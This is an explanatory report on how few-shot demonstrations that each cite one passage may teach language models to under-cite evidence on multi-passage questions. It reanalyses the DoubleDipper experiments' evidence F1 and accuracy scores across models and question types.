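# Shortcut learning from narrow demonstrations: why models may learn to retrieve one passage when several are needed

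## What are demonstrations, shortcuts and multi-evidence questions?

Demonstrations are a few worked examples given to a language model (a program trained to continue text), each pairing an input with the output the user wants. If every demonstration happens to share a feature that the task does not require, nothing in the examples distinguishes that feature from the task. Shortcut learning from narrow demonstrations is the failure in which the model copies that feature along with the task.

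*Can Few-shot Work in Long-Context?* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt that could easily teach a model to retrieve one passage when it needs several. The prompt contains twenty numbered passages and three demonstrations. The first demonstration is about whether the botanical garden of the University of Strasbourg charges for admission, and its answer cites passage 15 and says that entry is free. The second is about the name of a Mexican town and uses passage 5. The third is about which community lies west of Marquette, Illinois, and cites passage 17. The real question is "Who was in charge of the state where Graft-De Rijp is located?" Passage 6 describes Graft-De Rijp as a former municipality in the Dutch province of North Holland. Passage 18 doesn't mention Graft-De Rijp, but it identifies Johan Remkes as the King's Commissioner of North Holland. The correct output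 cites both passages and gives Remkes's name.

Each of the three demonstrations cites one passage, though no instruction asks for only one. They do so because the researchers made each demonstration by picking a passage at random and having a model write a question about it. In *DoubleDipper* (2025), the final version of the work, the researchers call it surprising that models could handle questions like the last one after such demonstrations, though some models did much better than others. When does a model treat citing only one passage as part of the task?

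### Prompts, demonstrations and fine-tuning

In-context learning is when a model adapts to a task from demonstrations in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which presented GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations and called this the few-shot setting. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets an instruction but no demonstrations. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a chosen set of examples, usually thousands or more. A pattern in the fine-tuning data can therefore affect how the model responds to every later prompt, while a pattern in a prompt has no effect once that prompt is gone.

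Brown and colleagues listed as an advantage of few-shot prompting that it is less likely to teach a model "an overly narrow distribution" than fine-tuning on a large but narrow dataset. This is reasonable when comparing a model trained on fifty thousand similar examples with one that sees a dozen in its prompt. It is less reassuring when the dozen all share an irrelevant feature. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes few-shot prompting as giving the model a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, but such a pattern does not show which of its parts are essential.

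Zero-shot prompting avoids the problem because it uses no demonstrations, but it can leave the task unclear. Brown and colleagues point out that someone asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres has to guess what the table should contain. Demonstrations clarify the format, but a model may mistake the number of passages they cite for part of that format.

Each demonstration in the Graft-De Rijp prompt has a line for the question, a line for the evidence, with the passage number in square brackets, and a line for the answer. Language models write from left to right, so a model that follows this layout cites its passages before it writes an answer. Cattan and colleagues compare the evidence line to a structured chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before answering. The line also lets a reader check where the answer came from. A model can be prompted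 to do this without demonstrations. In one comparison condition, the researchers instead instruct it to identify the relevant passage or passages first, which helps distinguish a shortcut from other faults.

### Shortcuts

The technical sense of "shortcut" predates prompting with demonstrations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its toy experiment, a small network learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the researchers varied the positions, because it had learned location rather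 than shape. The training pictures fitted at least two other rules as well as the intended one, shape. The network could sort them by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which examples they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails on examples that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended solution still works.

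"Cite one passage" is a shortcut in this sense. It produces the same citations as "cite every passage the answer depends on" for all three demonstrations, and for any other question that needs only one passage. A developer who tested the prompt on such questions would see nothing wrong. The two rules produce different citations only for multi-evidence questions, whose answers need two or more evidence passages.

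Song, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to prompts in a survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. They distinguish instinctive shortcuts, which a model has from training, from acquired shortcuts, which it picks up from the demonstrations, mainly when these are skewed. For example, if the word "flowers" appears only in demonstrations with a positive label, the model then labels a gloomy sentence about flowers as positive. Most of the acquired shortcuts in the survey tie a feature of the input, such as a word, a topic or a writing style, to a label. They do not include the number of cited passages, which is a property of the output. The most similar shortcut in the survey is probably the tendency to repeat whichever answer appears most often in the demonstrations.

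### Questions that need several passages

The Graft-De Rijp question comes from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multi-hop questions, or chains, in which one passage supplies the name that leads to the next. Each chain joins two to four single questions and comes with twenty paragraphs. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three steps: he died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

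Comparison questions can need several passages for a different reason. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) includes the question of whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. A reader can look up the two bands in either order, but has to look up both. How many articles a comparison needs depends on its wording. Yang and colleagues note that one article is enough to settle which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK, while asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both.

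List questions can need many more passages. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) contains questions such as "What players were drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?", which have at least five answers each and about thirteen on average, spread over many paragraphs. Questions in *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) draw on 43 Wikipedia pages on average, with a median of 12. Other questions simply have two parts. One in *Dhara Bench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark for Indian knowledge systems, asks what Nachiketa requested as his first boon in the Kaṭha Upaniṣad and how Yama replied. A passage that contains only the request supports only half of the answer.

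The wording of a question does not always show how many passages are needed to answer it. Asking for somebody's paternal grandfather sounds like asking for one fact, but the answer may require two passages, one naming the father and another naming the father's father. *ConRAG* (2026) describes benchmark questions of this type, in which a logical rule combines two relations into one, so the question does not mention the intermediate person. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions on scientific papers, experts classified each question by the evidence they had linked to it rather than by its wording. About 46% of the questions needed one region of a page, and the rest needed several. A model that estimates how many passages it needs from the question alone will sometimes be wrong, with or without demonstrations.

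The opposite error also occurs, when a question appears to need two passages but needs only one. Trivedi and colleagues discuss a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which a certain author is best known. The question identifies the author through another of his books, so it seems to require two steps. But the passages mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer without first identifying the author from the other book. Yang and colleagues judged about 6% of a sample of their own test questions to be answerable from one of the two paragraphs.

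Such gaps matter because a model can do better by skipping steps than by working through them. Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right with probability *p*, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*. Working through all *k* steps succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*, while skipping to the last step can succeed with probability *r* however long the chain is. With *p* at 0.9 and four steps, the full route succeeds at most about 66% of the time, so skipping is more likely to succeed if *r* is 0.7. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted *r* to be below *p*^*k*. They trained models on the later questions with the earlier answer blanked out and discarded the questions that these models could still answer, which left 26.5% of the candidates. Where a dataset lacks such a filter, a model that cites one passage for a "two-passage" question may have cited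 everything it needed.

### A shortcut or an inability?

When a question needs two passages and a model cites only one, it may have learned a shortcut from the demonstrations, or it may be unable to find the second passage. In the Graft-De Rijp case, the model has to read passage 6, extract the name North Holland, and look again for a passage that shares almost no wording with the question.

Early results suggest how much harder this makes a chain question. Yang and colleagues tested a 2018 question-answering system first with ten paragraphs supplied per question, then with paragraphs it had to find across Wikipedia. Its answer score on questions with a linking entity fell from 59.1 to 30.4 out of 100. On comparisons it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7, which the researchers attributed to comparison questions usually naming both things they compare. The system is now obsolete, but the difference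 between the two kinds of question remains.

A model might also stop at one passage without having seen any demonstrations if it tends to skip steps in multi-hop reasoning, which is one of the instinctive shortcuts that Song and colleagues describe.

An experimenter can test the effect of demonstrations by giving the same model the same question with and without them, and asking for evidence passages both times. If the model cites passages 6 and 18 from the instruction alone but only passage 18 after three one-passage demonstrations, it could find both and the demonstrations changed what it did. If it cites one passage each time, the demonstrations are probably not the cause, and the model either can't find both passages or habitually stops at one. To help distinguish these, the experimenter can ask the second step as a separate question, about who heads the province of North Holland. A correct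 answer would show that the model can do that step alone, though it might still be failing to connect the steps.

The distinction has practical weight. New demonstrations might cure a shortcut, but they cannot be expected to supply a missing ability.

### Measuring the evidence

Researchers score cited passages by comparing them with the passages that annotators marked as necessary. Precision is the share of the cited passages that are correct. Recall is the share of the necessary passages that the model cited. Evidence F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which lies nearer to the lower value than an ordinary average does. With *C* for the set of cited passages, *G* for the annotated set and vertical bars for the number of passages in a set:

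precision = |*C* ∩ *G*| / |*C*|

recall = |*C* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

evidence F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that cites only passage 18 for the Graft-De Rijp question has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its evidence F1 is about 0.67. If it cites both correct passages and one incorrect passage, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. For this question, omitting a correct passage therefore lowers F1 more than adding an incorrect one.

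F1 is still fairly lenient towards a model that follows the one-passage rule. A single correct citation earns 2/(1 + *g*) on a question that needs *g* passages, which gives 0.67 for two passages, 0.5 for three and 0.4 for four. The validation set of MuSiQue has 1,252 two-step, 760 three-step and 405 four-step questions. A model that cited exactly one correct passage for each would average about 0.57. It would look like a middling retriever, although it would not have cited all the needed passages for any question.

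Models with different faults can also have the same average score. Yang and colleagues compute F1 for each question and then take the mean, as is usual. A model that always cites one of two necessary passages would average 0.67, and so would a model that cites both for two thirds of the questions and two wrong ones for the rest. The evidence count, the number of passages a model cites for one question, distinguishes them because it is always one for the first model and two for the second. The count cannot replace F1, since two citations may both be wrong.

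Annotations can mislead in the same way. For the Nachiketa question, *Dhara Bench* lists four passages that combine into four acceptable pairs, because a commentary can stand in for the verse it explains. A scorer that treated all four passages as necessary would give a model that retrieved one of these pairs an F1 of 0.67, the same score a model gets for retrieving only half of the evidence for the Graft-De Rijp question.

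## What happens when every demonstration cites one passage?

In the main experiment on one-passage demonstrations, four of eight models became better at identifying evidence and four became worse. Most of the losses were on synthetic True/False questions, which differ from the demonstrations in other ways besides the number of passages they need. On ordinary questions that need several passages, scores mostly held steady or rose.

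### How the demonstrations are made

Cattan and colleagues developed the DoubleDipper method to reduce the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that few-shot prompting needs when the input is long. A conventional demonstration of how to answer a question from a long text includes its own long text, which can add a few thousand tokens to the prompt. DoubleDipper reuses the passages that come with the real question, so each demonstration adds only a few lines.

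The procedure for each real question has five steps:

1. A program picks three passages at random from the input, each at least two sentences long.
2. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with downloadable weights, reads one of these passages at a time and writes a question and answer for it.
3. The program adds the passage's number to each pair as its evidence line.
4. It puts the three demonstrations after the passages and before the real question.
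5. The model under test writes the numbers of its evidence passages and then its answer.

The researchers chose Gemma 2 2B, the smallest and most efficient model in the experiment, so that this extra step would take little compute. They checked 150 of its pairs by hand and judged 93.5% correct, meaning that the question made sense and the passage contained the answer. Faulty demonstrations therefore probably don't explain much of what follows.

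The demonstrations are uniform in other ways too. Gemma's instructions call for a simple question with a concise answer that appears word for word in the passage. A model could learn the rule "cite one passage" from three such examples, but it could also learn "cite the passage that contains the answer's exact words". Both rules fit nearly every demonstration but can fail on harder questions.

### The models and the questions

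The researchers tested three commercial Google models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Nano) and five models with downloadable weights (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B). Gemma 2 2B had also written the demonstrations. Each model answered 5,500 questions from seven test sets. The researchers chose these sets because annotators had marked the evidence in all of them.

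| Test set | Questions | What each question requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-in-the-middle ("Lost") | 2,500 | One passage out of twenty |
| HotpotQA | 500 | Two passages, chained or compared |
| 2Wiki | 500 | Two or more passages |
| MuSiQue | 500 | A chain of two to four passages |
| MonoRel | 500 | Two statements, such as "X is younger than Z" and "Z is younger than Y" |
| People in Rooms (PIR) | 500 | Which room a person is in, and what that room is like |
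| Simplified RuleTaker (SRT) | 500 | A logical rule and two facts |

HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue contain questions about real people, places and works. MonoRel, PIR and SRT are parts of FLenQA, a benchmark of synthetic True/False questions. Its makers hid the key sentences in irrelevant text of varying length to measure how much the extra length hurts performance. Cattan and colleagues used the versions with 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. In Lost, the passage with the answer comes 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th, with 500 questions for each position.

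The most useful comparison is with the zero-shot prompt that also asks for evidence. Both prompts produce a list of passage numbers, so the researchers could compute evidence F1 for each. A third prompt asked only for an answer, so it has no evidence score.

### Evidence scores with and without demonstrations

The table below gives evidence F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The first three columns of numbers are the researchers' reported averages over all seven test sets, weighted equally. The last column was recalculated for this report from their published scores, leaving out Lost, the only set whose questions need just one passage.

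| Model | Instruction only | With demonstrations | Change | Change without Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 83.7 | 86.3 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 75.7 | 79.1 | +3.4 | +4.2 |
| Gemini Nano | 68.1 | 69.9 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 39.1 | 45.6 | +6.5 | +4.4 |
| Gemma 9B | 61.9 | 57.0 | −4.9 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 61.4 | −0.3 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6 | 43.8 | −2.8 | −5.4 |
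| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.0 | 58.9 | −1.1 | −2.8 |

Cattan and colleagues conclude that demonstrations teach evidence retrieval more effectively to commercial models than to open ones. Their explanation is that, although each demonstration cites only one passage, commercial models "can generalize better and predict multiple evidences". In support, they report that on the six sets that need several passages, Gemini Pro cited an average of 2 per question and Gemma 9B cited 1.2.

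The results on Lost fit this explanation. Nearly every model improved there, including all four whose overall average fell. Mistral gained 12.2 points, Llama 11.9 and Mixtral 9.8. A model that cites the right passage and one wrong one gets an F1 of 67 on Lost, and dropping the wrong passage raises that to 100. A habit of citing only one passage would therefore help on Lost and hurt elsewhere. Including Lost in the average makes the damage to multi-evidence questions look smaller than it was. Without Lost, Llama's loss grows from 0.3 to 2.4 points, though no model's change switches sign.

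Gemma 2B gained the most on the seven-set average even though it was the smallest open model tested, so its result doesn't fit a division between commercial and open models. About 2.7 points of its 6.5-point gain come from Lost, where its score rose from 14.0 to 33.1. It also started from the lowest score, so it may have had more to learn from seeing the task done. Writing the demonstrations itself might have helped too.

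The evidence counts are less persuasive than they could be because the researchers report them for only two of the eight models, and only for the prompt with demonstrations. Gemma 9B may have cited just as few passages without demonstrations.

HotpotQA questions have two annotated passages, so a model that always cites exactly one can reach an F1 score of at most 66.7. Gemma 9B scored 76.5 with the instruction and 78.4 with demonstrations. To reach 78.4, it must have cited more than one passage for at least 35% of the questions and averaged at least 1.35 passages per question. So it did not treat "cite one passage" as a fixed rule on HotpotQA. Since its overall average was 1.2, it must have cited fewer passages on some of the other sets.

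An average of 2 passages for Gemini Pro is not necessarily complete either, because some MuSiQue questions need three or four.

### Where the losses fall

The averages combine two kinds of multi-evidence question that had very different results. The next table shows how much evidence F1 changed on each set when demonstrations replaced the zero-shot prompt. The changes and means were again calculated from the published scores.

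| Model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Mean of these three | MonoRel | PIR | SRT | Mean of the True/False sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −2.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +2.1 | −0.4 | +18.1 | +6.6 |
| Gemini Flash | +3.7 | +1.4 | +3.6 | +2.9 | +7.8 | +7.6 | +0.8 | +5.4 |
| Gemini Nano | +1.9 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +9.0 | +2.9 | −6.2 | +1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | +5.0 | −1.1 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +11.3 | +13.2 | −5.8 | +6.2 |
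| Gemma 9B | +1.9 | −2.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 | −16.8 | −1.3 | −20.1 | −12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.5 | +15.7 | +1.3 | +9.2 | −15.1 | −12.0 | −15.0 | −14.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +2.7 | +1.0 | −2.8 | +0.3 | −16.0 | −3.7 | −13.3 | −11.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −1.9 | −2.0 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +12.2 | −1.0 | −25.1 | −4.6 |

On HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, 17 of the 24 scores rose, and none fell by more than 2.8 points. Llama's score on 2Wiki rose from 53.2 to 68.9. The researchers give no error margins, and with 500 questions per set, a change of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

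Gemini Pro had the largest average fall on these three sets, at 1.4 points. The fall is small, but Gemini Pro is the model the researchers present as generalising well. Its overall gain came almost entirely from SRT, where it rose from 62.8 to 80.9. Four of the five open models held steady or improved on the same three sets. If the experiment had used only natural multi-evidence questions, the results would not have suggested that commercial models handle one-passage demonstrations better than open ones.

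By contrast, eleven of the twelve True/False scores fell for the four models that did worse overall. The biggest falls were on SRT, where Mixtral went from 43.4 to 18.3 and Gemma 9B from 43.2 to 23.1. Gemini Nano and Gemma 2B also lost about six points each on SRT, although they gained on the other two True/False sets.

### The True/False questions as a rival explanation

The harm is concentrated in question sets that also differ from the demonstrations in form, although a one-passage rule should hurt on any question that needs several passages. The demonstrations ask for a name or a fact, and the passage contains the answer. A MonoRel question asks whether X is younger than Y, and no passage contains the answer "True". A model that had learned to look for the passage with the answer's exact words would not find one. On a HotpotQA question about a name, the same rule would at least lead the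 model to the last passage in the chain.

The SRT scores also seem too low to be explained only by models citing one passage per question. An SRT question needs two or three passages, depending on whether the logical rule counts as evidence as well as the facts. A model that cited one correct passage per question would score 67 if two are needed and 50 if three are. With demonstrations, Gemma 9B scored 23.1, Mixtral 18.3 and Mistral 4.2. If Gemma 9B cited exactly one passage per question, that passage was wrong more than half the time. These models must often have cited the wrong passages, or none.

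Citing fewer passages may still have contributed. A model that can't tell which of many passages matter is more likely to cite a correct one if it cites four than if it cites one. The researchers report only F1, but separate figures for precision and recall would help distinguish these possibilities. A model that only stops too early keeps its precision and loses recall, while one that cites the wrong passages loses both.

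MonoRel offers better evidence for a shortcut, particularly for Llama. With only the instruction, Llama scored 86.5, so it must have cited more than one passage for at least 59% of the questions, and it could clearly find both statements much of the time. With demonstrations it scored 71.4, close to the 66.7 that a model would get by always citing one correct statement. That score requires citing more than one passage for at least 14% of the questions. These percentages are minimums, so they do not prove that Llama cited fewer passages with demonstrations. But we would expect roughly this drop if Llama had learned from the demonstrations to cite only one passage.

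Even here the form of the question could be responsible, and neither explanation fits Mixtral's results well. Mixtral saw demonstrations made in the same way, and its MonoRel score rose from 69.4 to 81.6 while its SRT score collapsed. If it had learned to cite one passage, or if True/False questions as such had confused it, its MonoRel score should have fallen too. SRT may be harder because the model has to connect a general rule to particular facts, but that would not explain why demonstrations lowered the SRT score.

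### Why stable scores do not rule out the shortcut

Evidence F1 can rise while a model cites fewer of the passages it needs, so the results on the natural questions do not show that the shortcut hardly exists outside synthetic tests.

Suppose a question requires two passages. Given only the instruction, a model cites both of them and three irrelevant ones. Its precision is 2/5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 57. After seeing demonstrations that each cite one passage, it cites only one of the two correct passages. Its F1 rises to 67, although it leaves out half of the evidence.

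Something like this might have happened to Llama. With the instruction alone, it scored low on Lost (41.1) and 2Wiki (53.2), as it would if it cited too many passages there, and higher on the True/False sets. With demonstrations, the low scores rose and the high ones fell. A general tendency to cite fewer passages would have this effect, since it would help where Llama had cited too many and hurt where it had cited about the right number. But it can't fully explain the results, because Llama scored 73.7 on HotpotQA with demonstrations, above the ceiling for a model that always cites one passage. It must have cited more than one passage for at least a fifth of those questions.

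Mistral's HotpotQA score with demonstrations was 66.7, which is what a model would get by citing a single correct passage every time. Other mixtures of right and wrong citations could give the same score. Mistral had also scored 64.0 with the instruction alone, so if it cited only one passage, the demonstrations may not have been the cause.

### The first version found the opposite pattern

The figures above come from the revised preprint of October 2024. In the first version, from June 2024, Cattan and colleagues tested an older set of models, and the commercial ones got worse while the open ones improved sharply. With demonstrations written by PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, evidence F1 fell from 54.5 to 50.6 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and from 40.4 to 38.4 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It rose from 0.0 to 36.9 for Gemma 7B, from 0.0 to 30.3 for Llama 2 13B and from 11.5 to 41.5 for Mistral 7B.

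Without demonstrations, the open models scored 0.0 on all seven test sets, probably because they did not write passage numbers in a form that the scorer could read. The demonstrations showed them how to do this. The researchers suggested that the models did so badly because models are not usually trained in this kind of retrieval, but even a model that cited passages at random would sometimes be right.

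One-passage demonstrations can raise or lower evidence F1. They teach the model to write an evidence line, which raises the score, but they may also teach it to put only one number there, which lowers the score on multi-evidence questions. The published change is the sum of both effects. A model that can't follow the instruction to write an evidence line will therefore appear to benefit from the demonstrations even if it learns the shortcut from them. A model that already follows the instruction has little to gain, so its score can fall. By October 2024 the researchers had switched to newer open models, which could all follow the instruction to some extent, and most of them scored high enough without demonstrations for a loss to show.

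The split between natural and synthetic questions already appeared in June. Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 46.6 to 21.2 on SRT and from 75.9 to 68.0 on MonoRel, while its scores rose slightly on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and barely moved on 2Wiki. Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored lower on all three True/False sets, with the largest drop on MonoRel (39.4 to 24.6), and higher on all three natural ones. This split persisted between the two versions, while the contrast between commercial and open models reversed. The kind of question is therefore a better guide to where one-passage demonstrations do harm than whether the model is commercial or open.

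### The missing control

No run in either version used demonstrations that cite two passages. In the October version, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations from one to ten, let stronger models write them, and removed the evidence line. They judged all these variations by the answers, and every demonstration still used a single passage. Without a run that changes only the number of cited passages, it remains a plausible guess that the one-passage pattern caused the losses.

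The omission is understandable, because the researchers wanted a way to improve answers that needed few resources, and evidence retrieval was a secondary measure. Two passages picked at random from the same input are often unrelated, so a small model would struggle to write a sensible question that needs both. An experimenter could instead write the demonstrations by hand or take them from a dataset's training questions.

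Separating the two explanations would require demonstrations that vary both the form of the question and the number of passages it needs. One group of prompts would contain factual questions that need one passage, as in DoubleDipper. The other three would contain factual questions that need two passages, True/False questions that need one, and True/False questions that need two. If Gemma 9B's SRT score stayed near 23 with two-passage factual demonstrations but recovered with one-passage True/False ones, the cause would be the form of the question. If the reverse happened, the cause would be the number of passages. The test should also include Lost, because demonstrations that always cite two passages might teach a model to cite two when one is enough.

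A smaller uncertainty is that Cattan and colleagues do not specify whether the prompts with demonstrations keep the zero-shot prompt's explicit request for the relevant "passage(s)". If those prompts drop it, the models lost an instruction that allows for several passages when they gained three examples that each cite one. Part of the change in their scores could come from the missing instruction.

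### Later versions and newer models

The work appeared in conference proceedings in December 2025 under its new title. In the abstract, Cattan and colleagues report the same average improvement in answers as in the October 2024 preprint, 16 points over the prompt that asks only for an answer, and mention no newer models. All eight models in the October experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether current models would show the same losses on True/False questions.

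The closest newer work, *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), uses a measure similar to the evidence count. It examines errors by reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It defines a hop as a step in which the model takes evidence from a distinct document. The number of hops a model makes, *N*_model, can then be compared with the number in the annotated reasoning path, *N*_gold. When *N*_model is lower, the model has used too few documents.

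If DoubleDipper's one-passage demonstrations teach a shortcut, *N*_model should move towards one even when *N*_gold is two, three or four. If the demonstrations only confuse models about True/False questions, *N*_model could stay the same while the cited passages become less relevant.

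## Does citing too few passages make the answers wrong?

In the DoubleDipper experiment, citing too few passages usually did not make the answers wrong. Evidence F1 fell most on True/False questions, yet the same models mostly answered those questions better after seeing demonstrations. A model can use a passage without citing it, and some questions that seem to need two passages need only one. A model that stops citing passages early can also get a higher evidence F1.

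### When stopping early scores better

A model that cites one correct passage out of *n* necessary ones gets an evidence F1 of 2/(*n* + 1), which is about 67 out of 100 when two passages are necessary and 50 when three are. Mistral's score on SRT was far lower, at 4.2. If it cited one passage per question, that passage was correct only about 6% of the time with two necessary passages, or 8% with three.

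Now suppose that a question needs two passages and the model has already cited a correct one. If it stops, its F1 is 0.67. If it cites a second passage, its F1 is 1 when that passage is correct and 0.5 when it is wrong. With *p* for the probability that the second passage is correct:

expected F1 = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*p*

Citing a second passage averages more than the 0.67 for stopping only if *p* is above 1/3. At *p* = 0.25, a model that cites a second passage averages 0.63, but it finds all the evidence for a quarter of the questions instead of none. A model that picks the second passage at random from the nineteen left in a MuSiQue prompt has a *p* of about 0.05.

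For longer chains, consider a model that has cited *k* passages, all correct, on a question that needs *n*. One more citation raises its expected F1 only if the probability *p* that the citation is correct is above *k*/(*k* + *n*), which is half the current F1. For a second citation, this threshold is 1/4 when the question needs three passages and 1/5 when it needs four. The threshold rises with each correct citation, reaching 2/5 for the third passage of a three-passage question.

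A model that is bad at finding second passages can therefore get a higher evidence F1 by always citing only one. This does not explain why a model stops after one passage, since a prompted model gets no feedback on its F1.

### Better answers with worse evidence scores

Cattan and colleagues scored the answers separately from the citations. They used accuracy for Lost and the True/False sets, and answer F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, for HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue. Compared with the instruction that asks for evidence, the demonstrations improved the average answer score of all eight models, including the four whose average evidence F1 fell. The mean improvement across the eight models was 6.3 points.

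The table below gives those four models' accuracy on the True/False sets, first with the instruction and then with demonstrations.

| Model | MonoRel | PIR | SRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 82.0 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 95.0 | 59.4 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 91.2 | 65.4 → 90.6 | 50.8 → 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.2 → 68.4 | 62.4 → 88.8 | 49.6 → 50.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.8 → 91.8 | 73.6 → 86.0 | 50.6 → 47.8 |

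Accuracy rose in nine of the eleven combinations of model and question set in which evidence F1 fell. For example, Llama's evidence F1 on MonoRel fell from 86.5 to 71.4 while its accuracy rose by 19 points. On PIR, its evidence F1 fell from 66.9 to 54.9 while its accuracy rose by 25 points.

Both exceptions are on SRT, where three of the four models had little accuracy to lose. With either prompt, they scored close to 50%, about what guessing would get if True and False are equally common. Even with the instruction, Llama scored only 50.8 despite an evidence F1 of 67.8, so it apparently found many of the right sentences but couldn't apply the rule. Gemma 9B is the most likely case of a real loss of accuracy, because its evidence F1 on SRT nearly halved and its accuracy fell by 8 points, more than chance would usually produce with 500 questions.

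Answers can also get worse when citations improve. Llama's evidence F1 on 2Wiki rose by 15.7 points, but its answer F1 fell from 42.2 to 38.7. On Lost, where citing one passage is correct, evidence F1 rose for seven models, but five of them answered slightly less accurately.

Changes in evidence F1 and in answer scores are weakly linked across models. Answers improved by an average of 7.3 points for the four models whose evidence F1 rose, and by 5.3 points for the other four. Gemma 9B had both the largest fall in evidence F1 and the smallest improvement in answers. With just eight models, this is only a hint that losing evidence limits the improvement in answers.

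One reason for the mismatch is that the whole text stays in the prompt, so Llama could cite one MonoRel statement in its evidence line and still use both.

Models may also be able to answer MonoRel questions correctly from one statement instead of two. If a text contains the statements "X is younger than Z" and "Z is younger than Y", then X appears only as the younger person and Y only as the older one. A model that has seen only the first statement can guess that X is younger than Y. If all the questions have this structure, the guess will always be right, even though one statement doesn't prove it.

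### Demonstrations without evidence lines

Cattan and colleagues also removed the evidence line from the demonstrations and tested the five open models again. Their average answer score fell from 54.8 to 46.6, which suggests that citing evidence helps. But about two thirds of this drop comes from Llama, whose average fell from 59.9 to 32.7. The other four models lost an average of 3.5 points.

For these four, removing the evidence line lowered average answer F1 on HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue from 31.7 to 22.6, but slightly raised average accuracy on the True/False sets, from 73.4 to 74.5. So the evidence line helped on natural questions that need several passages, even though every demonstration cited only one. This run can't show whether citing two passages would have helped more.

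Llama scored 91.2 on MonoRel with the evidence line and 9.2 without it. Guessing between True and False should get about half the questions right, so Llama was probably writing most of its answers in a form that the scorer did not accept. The demonstrations ask for facts and their answers repeat words from a passage, which may have led Llama to reply with "yes", a name or a full sentence instead of True or False. This is an inference, because Cattan and colleagues do not describe how they scored the True/False answers.

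Two results count against this explanation. The other four open models saw the same kind of demonstrations and scored between 73 and 91 on MonoRel. Llama also had no such trouble when the demonstrations included an evidence line, and it is unclear why that line would help. A habit of citing one passage can't be the cause, because the demonstrations without that line cite no passages. Factual demonstrations can apparently disrupt a model's True/False answers for other reasons, which supports the suspicion that the form of the questions also affected the evidence scores.

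### "Two-passage" questions that need only one

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) found in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that many multi-hop questions require only one hop. In the standard version of HotpotQA, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which are supposed to be necessary. The researchers trained a model based on BERT, an early language model, to read each paragraph separately and take its answer from the most promising one. The model could not combine paragraphs, but its answer F1 was 67, close to the 70 of the best system they listed.

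One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve was created to protect. As in the question about the satirical novel, a reader can skip the first step, because only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal.

People can also answer many of these questions without both passages. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, in which one passage supplies the link to the other, and withheld the paragraph that didn't contain the answer. The students' answer F1 was 82, compared with 87 for another group who saw all ten paragraphs. The researchers then examined 100 bridge questions and judged that only 27 required multi-hop reasoning. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak to distract, as in the question about the reserve. Another 26 contained more clues than a reader needed, 8 were single-hop questions, and 4 had faulty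 annotations. Comparison questions were a better test of multi-hop reasoning, and the one-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that required both paragraphs.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a similar shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question asks what title the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel won in a 1992 vote. A system can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by matching a few keywords, without identifying the father. To block this shortcut, they added paragraphs about other people that matched the keywords but gave a false answer, such as "World's Best Defender". A standard system's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. When the system was also trained to mark the supporting sentences, the share fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%. Learning to identify evidence seems to have made the system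 less dependent on the shortcut.

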